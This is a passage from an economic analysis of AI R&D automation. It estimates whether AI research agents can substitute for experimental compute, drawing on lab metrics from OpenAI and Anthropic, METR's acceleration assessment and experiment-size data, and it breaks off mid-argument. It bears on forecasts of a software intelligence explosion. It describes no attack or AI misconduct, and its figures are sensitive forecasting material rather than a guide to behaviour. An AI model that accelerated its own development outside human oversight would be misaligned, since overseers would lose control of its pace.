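The two models can give opposite answers because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose. Labs have spent more and more on compute relative to wages. If compute is the input, their spending shifted toward something that got cheaper, as happens when σ is above 1, but if experiments are the input, it shifted toward something that got more expensive, as happens when σ is below 1.

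The second model also weakens the argument from eight orders of magnitude. Davidson found that argument fairly convincing against a low σ for raw compute, but replied that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has hardly grown. He guessed that it had shrunk a little over the past decade, because labs scaled up their largest training runs faster than their total compute.

Whitfill and Wu note that x doesn't matter if it is constant, because it is then absorbed into the constant term, but x probably changed over a decade. One of the main things extra research labor can do is find ways to learn more from small runs, and in this model all of that work raises x and isn't reflected in σ. So labor could still replace compute even if σ between labor and near-frontier experiments were zero.

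Suppose x grows with the frontier, in proportion to T^η. The coefficient on ln T then becomes (1 − σ)(1 − η). If η is 0, researchers have become no better at extrapolating, and the equation is the near-frontier model. If η is 1, an experiment of a given size stays equally informative as frontier models grow, so T drops out and the equation becomes the raw-compute model again. The difference between the two models is therefore how fast x has grown. With good data on research compute, a single regression could estimate both σ and η.

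### Training compute on both sides

Whitfill and Wu don't have such data, and this matters much more for the second estimate than for the first. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The left-hand side of their regression is therefore

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \ln T - \ln 3 - \ln H$$

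and ln T is also one of the explanatory variables on the right.

Least squares handles a sum on the left one term at a time, so the coefficient for the whole is the sum of the coefficients for the parts. Regressing ln T on ln(w/r) and ln T itself gives exactly 0 for ln(w/r) and exactly 1 for ln T. The ln 3 only changes the constant. That leaves headcount. If the regression

$$\ln H = a \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + b \ln T + \text{constant}$$

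describes how headcount moved, then Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is −a, and no information about research compute enters it. An estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, labs had 0.1 percent more staff when the relative price of labor was 1 percent higher. The same algebra applies to the version with local wages and to any smaller sample that uses the one-third ratio.

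The estimate would still be meaningful if the ratio had been constant. Each lab would then have had a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, and its staff should fall by σ percent when the relative price of labor rises by 1 percent and grow by σ percent when training compute grows by 1 percent. So b, the coefficient on training compute, should equal −a, where a is the coefficient on the relative price of labor. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from a alone and don't report b. Since headcounts grew a great deal and a is close to zero, b is probably well above zero. If so, the two coefficients imply different values of σ and the model doesn't fit.

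If the ratio of research compute to training compute was not constant, the estimate is wrong by exactly the amount that the ratio responded to prices. Suppose that, at a given level of training compute, labs raised research compute from one-third of training compute to three times that level as the relative price of labor rose tenfold. The correct estimate would then be 0.85 instead of −0.10. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because it assumes that "one of the inputs, number of frontier experiments, has been constant over time."

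The algebra also shows that adding training compute as a control was bound to change the estimate of σ whichever model is correct, because training compute makes up most of the left-hand side in these data. This removes their main argument against the raw-compute model, which is that the estimate should not change if that model is correct.

The first estimate has a milder version of the same problem. Because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, 2.58 measures how fast training compute per employee grew as the relative price of labor rose. Labs may have scaled up training for reasons that have little to do with replacing researchers, such as larger models working better and investors being willing to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems right for the first estimate but too favorable to the second.

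### The compute share

Spending data avoid the need to count researchers or chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that labs report what they call the capital share of research and development spending:

$$\text{compute share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending on labor, compute and other costs}} \times 100$$

They expect automation to raise this share, since a lab that hands work from employees to AI systems pays for chips instead of salaries. The measure is also practical because companies already track these costs for budgeting and taxes, and the figure would reveal less to competitors than a breakdown of how they use their compute.

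Chan and colleagues warn that the share can also rise because of larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste. Training runs have a large effect. According to press reports that Whitfill cited, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute's share was 59 percent. The one-to-three ratio implies another $3 billion for training, which would raise the share to 85 percent. If salaries are only 40 percent of total compensation, as Whitfill and Wu assume when they fill gaps in their wage data, the two shares fall to 36 and 70 percent.

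Price changes are harder to interpret because their effect depends on σ. Suppose a lab spends $60 on compute for every $40 on labor, and a chip shortage raises the price of compute by half. Until the lab can adjust, compute's share of spending rises from 60 to 69 percent. The lab then uses less compute and more labor, and the share stays above 60 percent if σ is below 1 but falls below 60 percent if σ is above 1.

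Even when automation raises the share, the increase doesn't show whether labor is replacing experiments. If the same lab, at the original prices, replaced half its employees with agents that cost as much as those employees did, it would spend 60 dollars on experiments, 20 on agents and 20 on people. Chan and colleagues' measure would rise from 60 to 80 percent, but the division between experiments and research labor would not change. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the share with data on how labs use their compute, which would show whether an increase came from agents or experiments.

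A narrower measure, the share of research spending that goes to experimental compute, with agents counted as labor, would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes costs and research has constant returns to scale, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1 percent. If experimental compute's share is 67 percent, 1 percent more of it raises research effort by 0.67 percent, and 1 percent more labor raises research effort by 0.33 percent. If σ is below 1 and labor keeps growing while experimental compute is fixed, compute's share approaches 100 percent.

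The share therefore shows how close a lab is to the ceiling. With S for the share as a fraction, the CES ceiling is the present pace of research multiplied by

$$S^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Experimental compute share | Remaining speedup, σ = 0.5 | Remaining speedup, σ = 0.71 | Remaining speedup, σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
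| 90% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Once the share reaches 90 percent, the three values of σ have similar implications. A forecaster who saw the share climb that high while agents were making labor cheaper could conclude, without knowing σ precisely, that the ceiling was near.

This depends on labs minimizing costs, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's early version guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by about 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. With those numbers, the company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader estimated that it actually spends 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of the predicted ratio. These are guesses, and Whitfill agreed only that the cost model might be too simple. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still useful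 in such cases because they reflect what the lab believes each input is worth. If so, a rising share is evidence of managers' beliefs, which may be mistaken.

### Spending and headcount up to 2026

No lab publishes a yearly series of research compute and research staff, so any update has to rely on growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips, presumably adjusted for their power, grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's experimental compute grows as fast as the total for all chips, and researchers remain a constant fraction of its staff, then compute per researcher grew by between 10 and 65 percent a year. In their own rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of both staff and experimental compute at threefold a year, which implies that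 compute per researcher did not grow.

These numbers aren't precise enough to show whether σ is low or high. If labor became 40 percent more expensive relative to compute each year, for example, 10 percent growth in compute per researcher would imply a σ of 0.28, and 65 percent growth would imply 1.49. Uncertainty about headcount alone is therefore enough to produce nearly the whole range of σ in dispute.

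Better data on Anthropic's spending became available on October 26, when its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned stock market listing was made public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

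Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If its staff continued to grow two- to threefold a year, spending per employee rose by between 28 and 92 percent. These figures are in dollars, so compute per employee grew faster than spending per employee if chips became cheaper, and more slowly if the AI boom made them more expensive.

But the expense combines research with serving customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, from 1.163 to 16.286 billion dollars, so compute for customers very likely took a growing share of the total. If research fell from 70 to 40 percent of compute spending, research compute spending grew only 2.2-fold. Research compute spending per employee would then have fallen by as much as 27 percent or risen by as much as 9 percent. These percentages for research are hypothetical, but they are consistent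 with the totals and could reverse the apparent trend.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to the right quantity. But ten small experiments raise that figure more than one large one does, so it can rise while compute per researcher falls.

Cunningham and colleagues list what labs could publish to fill the gap: staff numbers by role (researcher or engineer) and seniority, spending on experimental compute by area, and total annual research spending with an index of input prices. The index matters because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't, and no standard price index accounts for this difference.

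### Counting agents as researchers

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025. They regard this as safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and leaving out 2024 barely changes their estimates. The assumption no longer holds. If agents do as much work as *m* human researchers for every human on the staff, then effective research labor L is H(1 + m), and

$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{K}{H} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

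OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would make m equal to 3.1 if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one. Suppose that experimental compute per human researcher rose by 65 percent while agent use grew from almost nothing to that level. Experimental compute per unit of effective labor would then have fallen by 60 percent, so dividing by headcount would show a rise where there was a fall.

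The price of labor needs the same correction, since salaries don't measure what agents' work costs. Suppose that, relative to the price of compute, wages doubled over the same period while agents halved the cost of a unit of research labor. An analyst using headcount and wages would see compute per researcher rise by 65 percent and would calculate a σ of 0.72. With agents' work included in both the quantity and the price of labor, compute per unit of labor fell by 60 percent, so σ is 1.31. Only the first value implies a ceiling on the pace of research.

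Agent-workdays are a poor unit because a thousand agents making small changes to code may contribute less than one person who picks the right experiment. A lab might estimate m by asking how many more people it would need to do the same research without agents, but the estimate would depend on which tasks it considered and how good those people were.

Human headcount by itself is no more reliable as a sign of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of AI researchers at each company, excluding product and business staff, because a fall could mean that a few researchers with AI tools now do the work of many. They also expect that people may become more valuable before automation is complete. As long as research needs humans for something, such as deciding its overall direction, cheap agents make the people who do it more productive, so a lab may want to hire more of these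 people. Its headcount would then keep growing while agents took over most of the work.

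## What does the labs' use of AI research agents show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much research work their agents do. The units range from hours and dollars to lines of code, and most are hard to convert into human work. Only one headline figure is a share of compute, which could help estimate σ.

### Hours, tokens and lines of code

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran for its research organization in mid-August and converted them to eight-hour days. The result is about 25 hours of running time per human workday, equivalent to one agent running nonstop for each person in the organization. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

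In an hour, an AI agent can get much more done than a person, or nothing useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Anthropic's model Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. At that rate, one agent-workday would equal 8 to 12 human workdays. But agents also spend hours on tasks they fail. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

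OpenAI's spending figures are based on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work. The median researcher uses 600 dollars' worth a day, while one at the 90th percentile uses more than 7,000 dollars' worth, so a minority probably accounts for most of the use. Both figures are calculated at the prices outside developers pay, so they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI if those prices include a profit margin.

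Tokens don't measure compute reliably either. In the six months when the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold, OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens grew only about 22-fold. If both figures cover the same agents, each token took at least 4.5 times as much compute at the end as at the beginning, perhaps because the models were larger. But the token figure may include sales and marketing staff, whose use could have grown more slowly.

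Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged that May. In its October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Unless Anthropic counted code differently in the filing, that amount rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

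Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more ambitious estimate, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work. The rating scale is based on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and grades each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

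A contributor to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog objected that the fraction of work done by AI is nearly useless as a measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude nobody would have done it. Work like this raises the share of work that AI leads without replacing anything people used to do.

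### Dividing compute between agents and experiments

The split of research compute between agents and experiments avoids the problem of converting agents' work into human work. Suppose for now that agents do all the research labor, and that one unit of it takes c units of compute. Then L units of labor take cL of research inference compute, and c is also the price of labor relative to experimental compute. A cost-minimizing lab's ratio of experimental compute to labor, K/L, is therefore proportional to c^σ. Dividing by c gives the ratio of experiments to agents in the lab's use of chips:

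$$\frac{K}{cL} = \text{constant} \times c^{\sigma-1}$$

If agents become ten times cheaper, this ratio is multiplied by 10^(1−σ). It rises 3.2-fold if σ is 0.5, stays the same if σ is 1, and falls to a tenth if σ is 2. The table applies this to a lab that starts by spending five times as much on experiments as on agents.

| σ | Agent work per unit of experimental compute | Experiment spending relative to agent spending (initially 5) | Agents' share of research compute (initially 17%) |
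|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 15.8 | 6% |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times as much | 9.7 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 0.5 | 67% |

Agents do more work per experiment in every row, but their share of the chips grows only if σ is above 1. The equation doesn't include wages or chip prices, so it avoids much of the guesswork in Whitfill and Wu's data.

Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute use among their proposed metrics and think companies could track it fairly easily. Because the figure is sensitive, they suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as an industry-wide total. Compute allocation is also one of the three measurements Anthropic wants frontier labs to track. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose it partly because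 compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Dividing compute into training and inference wouldn't be enough to separate labor from experiments, because many experiments consist largely of inference. When a lab tests a new way of training a model by trial and error, for instance, the model generates huge numbers of attempts, and the compute used to generate them is part of the experiment. If an agent wrote the code for the test, only the compute that ran the agent counts as labor.

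Better algorithms can also hide the effect of agents needing less compute. Suppose an improvement halves the compute that agents need and also lets researchers learn as much as before from experiments half the size. Agents and experiments then need the same compute relative to each other as before, so the split stays the same at any σ. But if research needs near-frontier experiments, the improvement reduces only the compute that agents need, and the split should move unless σ is close to 1. An unchanged split could therefore mean either that σ is close to 1 or that the compute needed for agents and for experiments fell by the same proportion.

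### Why growth from near zero is misleading

OpenAI's 100-fold increase seems to point to a very high σ. If agents' share of research compute rose from 0.1 to 10 percent and the rest went to experiments, the ratio of experiment compute to agent compute would have fallen from 999 to 9, or about 110-fold. According to the equation, a σ of 2 would require agents to have become about 110 times cheaper in six months, and a σ of 1.5 about 12,000 times cheaper. If σ is 1 or less, no fall in the cost of agents could have raised their share.

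The equation doesn't apply, however, because people were still doing most of the research labor when the increase began. Consider a lab where σ is zero, so that it always uses 100 units of labor with 600 units of experimental compute. Agents can do one unit of that labor in January and 60 units in July, and each unit they do takes one unit of compute. As agents replace people, the agents' share of research compute rises from 0.17 to 9.1 percent, or about 55-fold, but the lab still runs the same experiments with the same total labor.

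Agents did take on many new tasks in this period. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI found that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, across several levels of difficulty. When researchers find that an agent can do a new kind of task, they start using it for that, even if its price per token hasn't changed. This could explain almost all of the early growth.

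The split will be easier to interpret once agents do nearly all the labor they are going to do. If Claude led only 26 percent of the work at Anthropic in August, that point was still some way off. A lab could interpret the split sooner for the kinds of work that agents have already taken over. Where agents write almost all the code, for example, a further fall in their cost can't cause the lab to replace many more human programmers. If the lab then moved chips from experiments to coding agents, the likelier explanation would be that extra programming, such as more careful testing before a run, was reducing the number of experiments it needed.

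### From faster researchers to faster research

Another possible clue is the gap between researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the amount of useful work researchers get done, and research uplift, the factor by which it raises the pace of progress. The lower σ is, the further research uplift should fall behind researcher uplift, because faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

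In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) put the effect on overall progress "well short" of a doubling.

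In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated how much AI raises the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the increase in the company's code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, then in a Cobb-Douglas model an eightfold increase in code multiplies their output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa considered several reasons this might be too high. If AI mostly speeds up code that matters little, the multiplier is between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR experiment, code that developers wrote with AI was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as code written without it, and the middle of that range would lower the multiplier to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagree.

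The uplift estimate of 2.8 depended little on the choice of model. Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work (a different quantity from σ) and got an uplift of 2.75 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 with an elasticity of 2. But these results are close because of a mathematical coincidence that holds only for increases near eightfold. For the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's filing, the same formulas give uplifts of 3.7 and 12, respectively. Code output has therefore become a much worse guide to researcher uplift as it has grown.

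Kwa converts researcher uplift to research uplift with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, with σ equal to 1. Under this formula, a researcher uplift of 2.8 produces a research uplift of 1.8, and a research uplift of 2 would require a researcher uplift of 3.5. The table extends the calculation to other values of σ.

| σ | Research uplift with 4× labor | With 10× labor | With 40× labor | Ceiling |
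|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.71 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.83 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | none |

With four times the labor, research is between 1.7 and 2.1 times as fast in every row of the table. Uncertainty about researcher uplift could account for this whole range. If σ is 1 and the true uplift is 2.5, as Kwa estimates, research is 1.7 times as fast, the same as with an uplift of 4 and a σ of 0.5. The weights matter just as much. If labor has a weight of one-third instead of 0.55, four times the labor makes research only 1.6 times as fast, even when σ is 1. So any σ in the table is compatible with research having sped up less than researchers have. The rows differ clearly only at much larger multiples of labor, such as 40.

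Anthropic has made one claim about multiples that large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Ten times a fourfold uplift is 40. If 40 times the labor only doubled progress, σ would be about 0.47 with Greenblatt's weights, which is below even the range for American manufacturing. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the claim and guesses that speeding up labor about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

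The disagreement may partly be about what counts as progress. Overall progress includes gains from larger training runs, which agents don't directly speed up. If half of all progress comes from larger runs, progress from research has to triple for the total to double. If 40 times the labor produces that tripling, the implied σ is 0.62 instead of 0.47. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate of research uplift, so outsiders can't tell which definition it used.

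### When labs add compute as well

By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead compared the company's pace of AI development with its pace a year earlier and found that it had roughly doubled, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported. METR attributed 80 percent of this acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

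Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80 percent is too high because a lab with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more compute. If agents double research labor and the lab then doubles its experimental compute, the ratio of labor to compute returns to its old level. With constant returns to scale, each unit of compute then contributes as much as before, so if compute was worth buying at the old price, the additional compute is too. Under Greenblatt's weights, AI gets 55 percent of the credit for the combined effect. Splitting METR's 80 percent this way attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute.

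This argument doesn't depend on σ. The lab would restore the old proportion whether labor and compute were close substitutes or nearly useless without each other. Therefore, the fact that experiments and agent labor have grown together at OpenAI is not evidence of a low σ.

Tadepalli's division of the credit assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion. It may not have, because chips were too scarce or serving customers was more profitable, and in that case less of the acceleration came from compute. One could also object that AI deserves the credit for compute that was worth buying only because of AI. Either division is defensible for explaining the past year, but Tadepalli's is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, because hardware would be fixed and additional compute could not contribute.

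### Automation without substitution

Agent-workdays, lines of code and the share of work that Claude leads all measure automation, meaning how much of the labor AI does. They don't measure whether labor is replacing compute. For example, two labs might each run 100 experiments a month before adopting agents. With agents, the first lab codes and runs 200 experiments, using twice the compute, and finds twice as many improvements. The second has its agents examine 200 ideas, rejects 150 without testing them and runs 50 experiments, which yield as many improvements as its original 100 did. Both labs could report 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, but only the second has substituted labor for compute.

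The kinds of work OpenAI's agents do suggest that it is more like the first lab. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using Epoch's categories. In January, most went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Writing code and fixing infrastructure mainly make it easier to run more experiments, while a researcher who is planning might decide that an experiment is unnecessary. The evidence is weak, though, because a plan of a few hundred words can avoid the need for a large run, and an agent that monitors a run can stop it early when it goes wrong.

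Replacing experiments also takes good judgment about what to try. Anthropic tested this judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice and rated the proposal better 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. An agent like this could catch some wasteful experiments, but a lab that let it overrule good researchers would often do worse.

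Anthropic's clearest example of using labor to save compute is a test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Faster code lets a lab run the same experiment with fewer chips, so cheap agents substitute labor for compute when they do optimization that nobody had time for. Anthropic warns against treating 52 times as a real-world speedup, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and people have presumably already worked hard on the code for a lab's most expensive training runs.

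In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full potential. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They automated the research, but the comparison can't show whether they substituted labor for compute, because the two teams didn't have the same budget for experiments. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the usual risk of replacing large experiments with small ones.

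To distinguish substitution from automation, a lab would have to report how much experimental compute it uses for each improvement that reaches its main training runs. If that amount fell as agent labor grew, labor might be replacing compute. But improvements differ in size, and they may get harder to find, which would push the amount up even if substitution was happening. A lab could reduce this problem by comparing its own projects over the same months to see whether those with more agent labor needed less compute for similar gains. However, teams might also use more agents on the problems that take the least compute to test.

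## Are labs running more of their experiments at small scale?

If cheap labor lets a lab get the same improvements from less experimental compute, the lab would most likely do so by replacing large runs with small ones. A shift toward small experiments would therefore be a sign of substitution. Whether one has happened depends on whether an observer counts runs or adds up the compute they use, and on whether "small" is defined in absolute terms or relative to the largest training runs of the time.

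### Four definitions that disagree

Suppose a lab's largest training run uses 1,000 units of compute, and the lab also does 100 experiments of 5 units each and 10 of 50. Three years later, its largest run uses 10,000 units, and it does 2,000 experiments of 1 unit each, 100 of 50 and 5 of 600.

| Definition of a small run | Measured by | At first | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 units | Share of runs | 91% | 95% |
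| Under 10 units | Share of experimental compute | 50% | 20% |
| Under 1% of the largest run | Share of runs | 91% | 99.8% |
| Under 1% of the largest run | Share of experimental compute | 50% | 70% |

If "small" is defined by an absolute threshold, small runs became more common but used a much smaller share of the compute. Their share of the compute rose if the threshold is relative.

The number of runs is a poor indicator of substitution, because labs start many tiny runs just to check that their code works. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of 3,534 runs behind Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the research lab Kyutai. Runs that took less than one GPU-day (one chip working for a day) made up 42 percent of the total and used a negligible amount of compute. The 13 percent of runs that took more than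 about a GPU-month used 89 percent of the compute, and 19 runs alone used 30 percent.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the published shares imply that the final pretraining run for Moshi's main model took about five GPU-years. A GPU-month is less than 2 percent of that. Almost nine in ten of Kyutai's runs were therefore tiny compared with the final one, but almost nine-tenths of its compute went to runs that were a sizeable fraction of the final run.

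The share of compute in relatively small runs is the measure most relevant to the debate about compute bottlenecks, but it can change even when the experiments don't. In the example, the 50-unit runs count as large at first and small later only because the largest run has grown. Runs can also go from small to large if the largest run shrinks, because each experiment then becomes a bigger fraction of it. OpenAI used to scale up training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

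Model size is also a poor guide to the size of an experiment, because researchers can keep an experiment small by training a full-size model only briefly. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na et al., 2025) reports 813 development runs for a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab. About two-thirds of these runs, and of the GPU-hours they took, went to models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the largest in the series. But the average run at 7 billion parameters took only about 720 GPU-hours, whereas pretraining the institute's later Olmo 3 model of the same size took 234,000.

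### The split between experiments and final training

No frontier lab publishes the sizes of its runs, so outsiders have mostly had to work with totals. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch doubled the second figure because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years in its accounts, which Epoch assumed to be two. It also estimated that OpenAI's final training runs for models released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025 cost about half a billion dollars.

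The largest item was GPT-4.5, and its cost is very uncertain. Epoch estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the low ends gives $130 million, and combining the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

The estimate also means that most of the $3 billion reported as "training" did not pay for the final runs of released models. Whitfill and Wu relied on those reports when they set research compute at a third of training compute. If everything except final runs counts as research, the ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI was more than nine to one.

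Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the split directly for the Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 percent. The table lists this result with those for Moshi and the three companies that Denain and Wu compared. The last column shows how many times each developer could have repeated the final training with the remaining compute.

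| Developer or model | Unit | Final training's share | Possible repeats of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% | 4.6 |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% | more than 24 |

Novelty seems to account for some of the differences. Kyutai used about 6.5 times the compute of the final run to develop Moshi's fairly standard language model, and about 40 times to develop the main speech model, which had few precedents. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also warn that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments' share of the calculations is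 lower than their share of the spending.

Of these developers, only the Allen Institute has figures for two generations of models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell write that development's share rose from about 50 percent to 82 percent. The rise was probably larger, because in the 2025 paper, development had half the environmental impact of training, or a third of the total. Development took about 41 percent of GPU-hours.

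They attribute the rise to additional stages of training, each of which needs its own experiments. For mid-training, a short stage on selected data that follows pretraining, the institute spent 2.4 million GPU-hours on experiments, including those on data mixtures, and only 62,000 on the final runs. But within pretraining alone, development took 68.5 percent of the compute, which is also well above the earlier total, so the new stages can explain only part of the increase.

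These totals don't show whether experiments got smaller. OpenAI's remaining 4.5 billion dollars could have bought nine runs that each cost as much as all its final training combined, or 9,000 runs at a thousandth of that cost each. It is also unclear how substitution would change the split. A lab that learned to replace large experiments with small ones might spend less on experiments, or it might use the savings to test more ideas.

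### More experiments per researcher

OpenAI's record for experiments per active experimenter dates from August 2026 and covers the period since January 2025. Since a researcher with a given amount of compute can run more experiments only by making them smaller, the record might look like a shift to small scale. The relation is

$$\text{average size of an experiment} = \frac{\text{experimental compute per experimenter}}{\text{experiments per experimenter}}$$

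and, as OpenAI notes, its compute grew over the period as well. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If experimental compute per experimenter tripled as well, the number of experiments per experimenter would have to more than triple before the average experiment got any smaller. A record alone doesn't show that it did.

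Average experiment size could also fall while researchers run as many large experiments as before. If a researcher runs ten large experiments a month and agents add ninety tiny ones to catch bugs, the number of experiments per researcher rises tenfold and the average size falls by almost 90 percent. The tiny experiments replace large ones only if they make some of the large ones unnecessary.

### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

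Whether small experiments can replace large ones in general is still an open question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. Its coauthors include Davidson, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

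In the Forethought note, Davidson argues that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1 percent of a lab's compute. He writes that the number of these experiments the world could run fell significantly over the past ten years, which should have slowed progress if it depended on them. Progress didn't slow, so researchers can presumably extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute.

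One weakness of this argument is that labor grew enormously over the same decade. Suppose σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight. With E for near-frontier experiments and L for labor, the CES formula becomes

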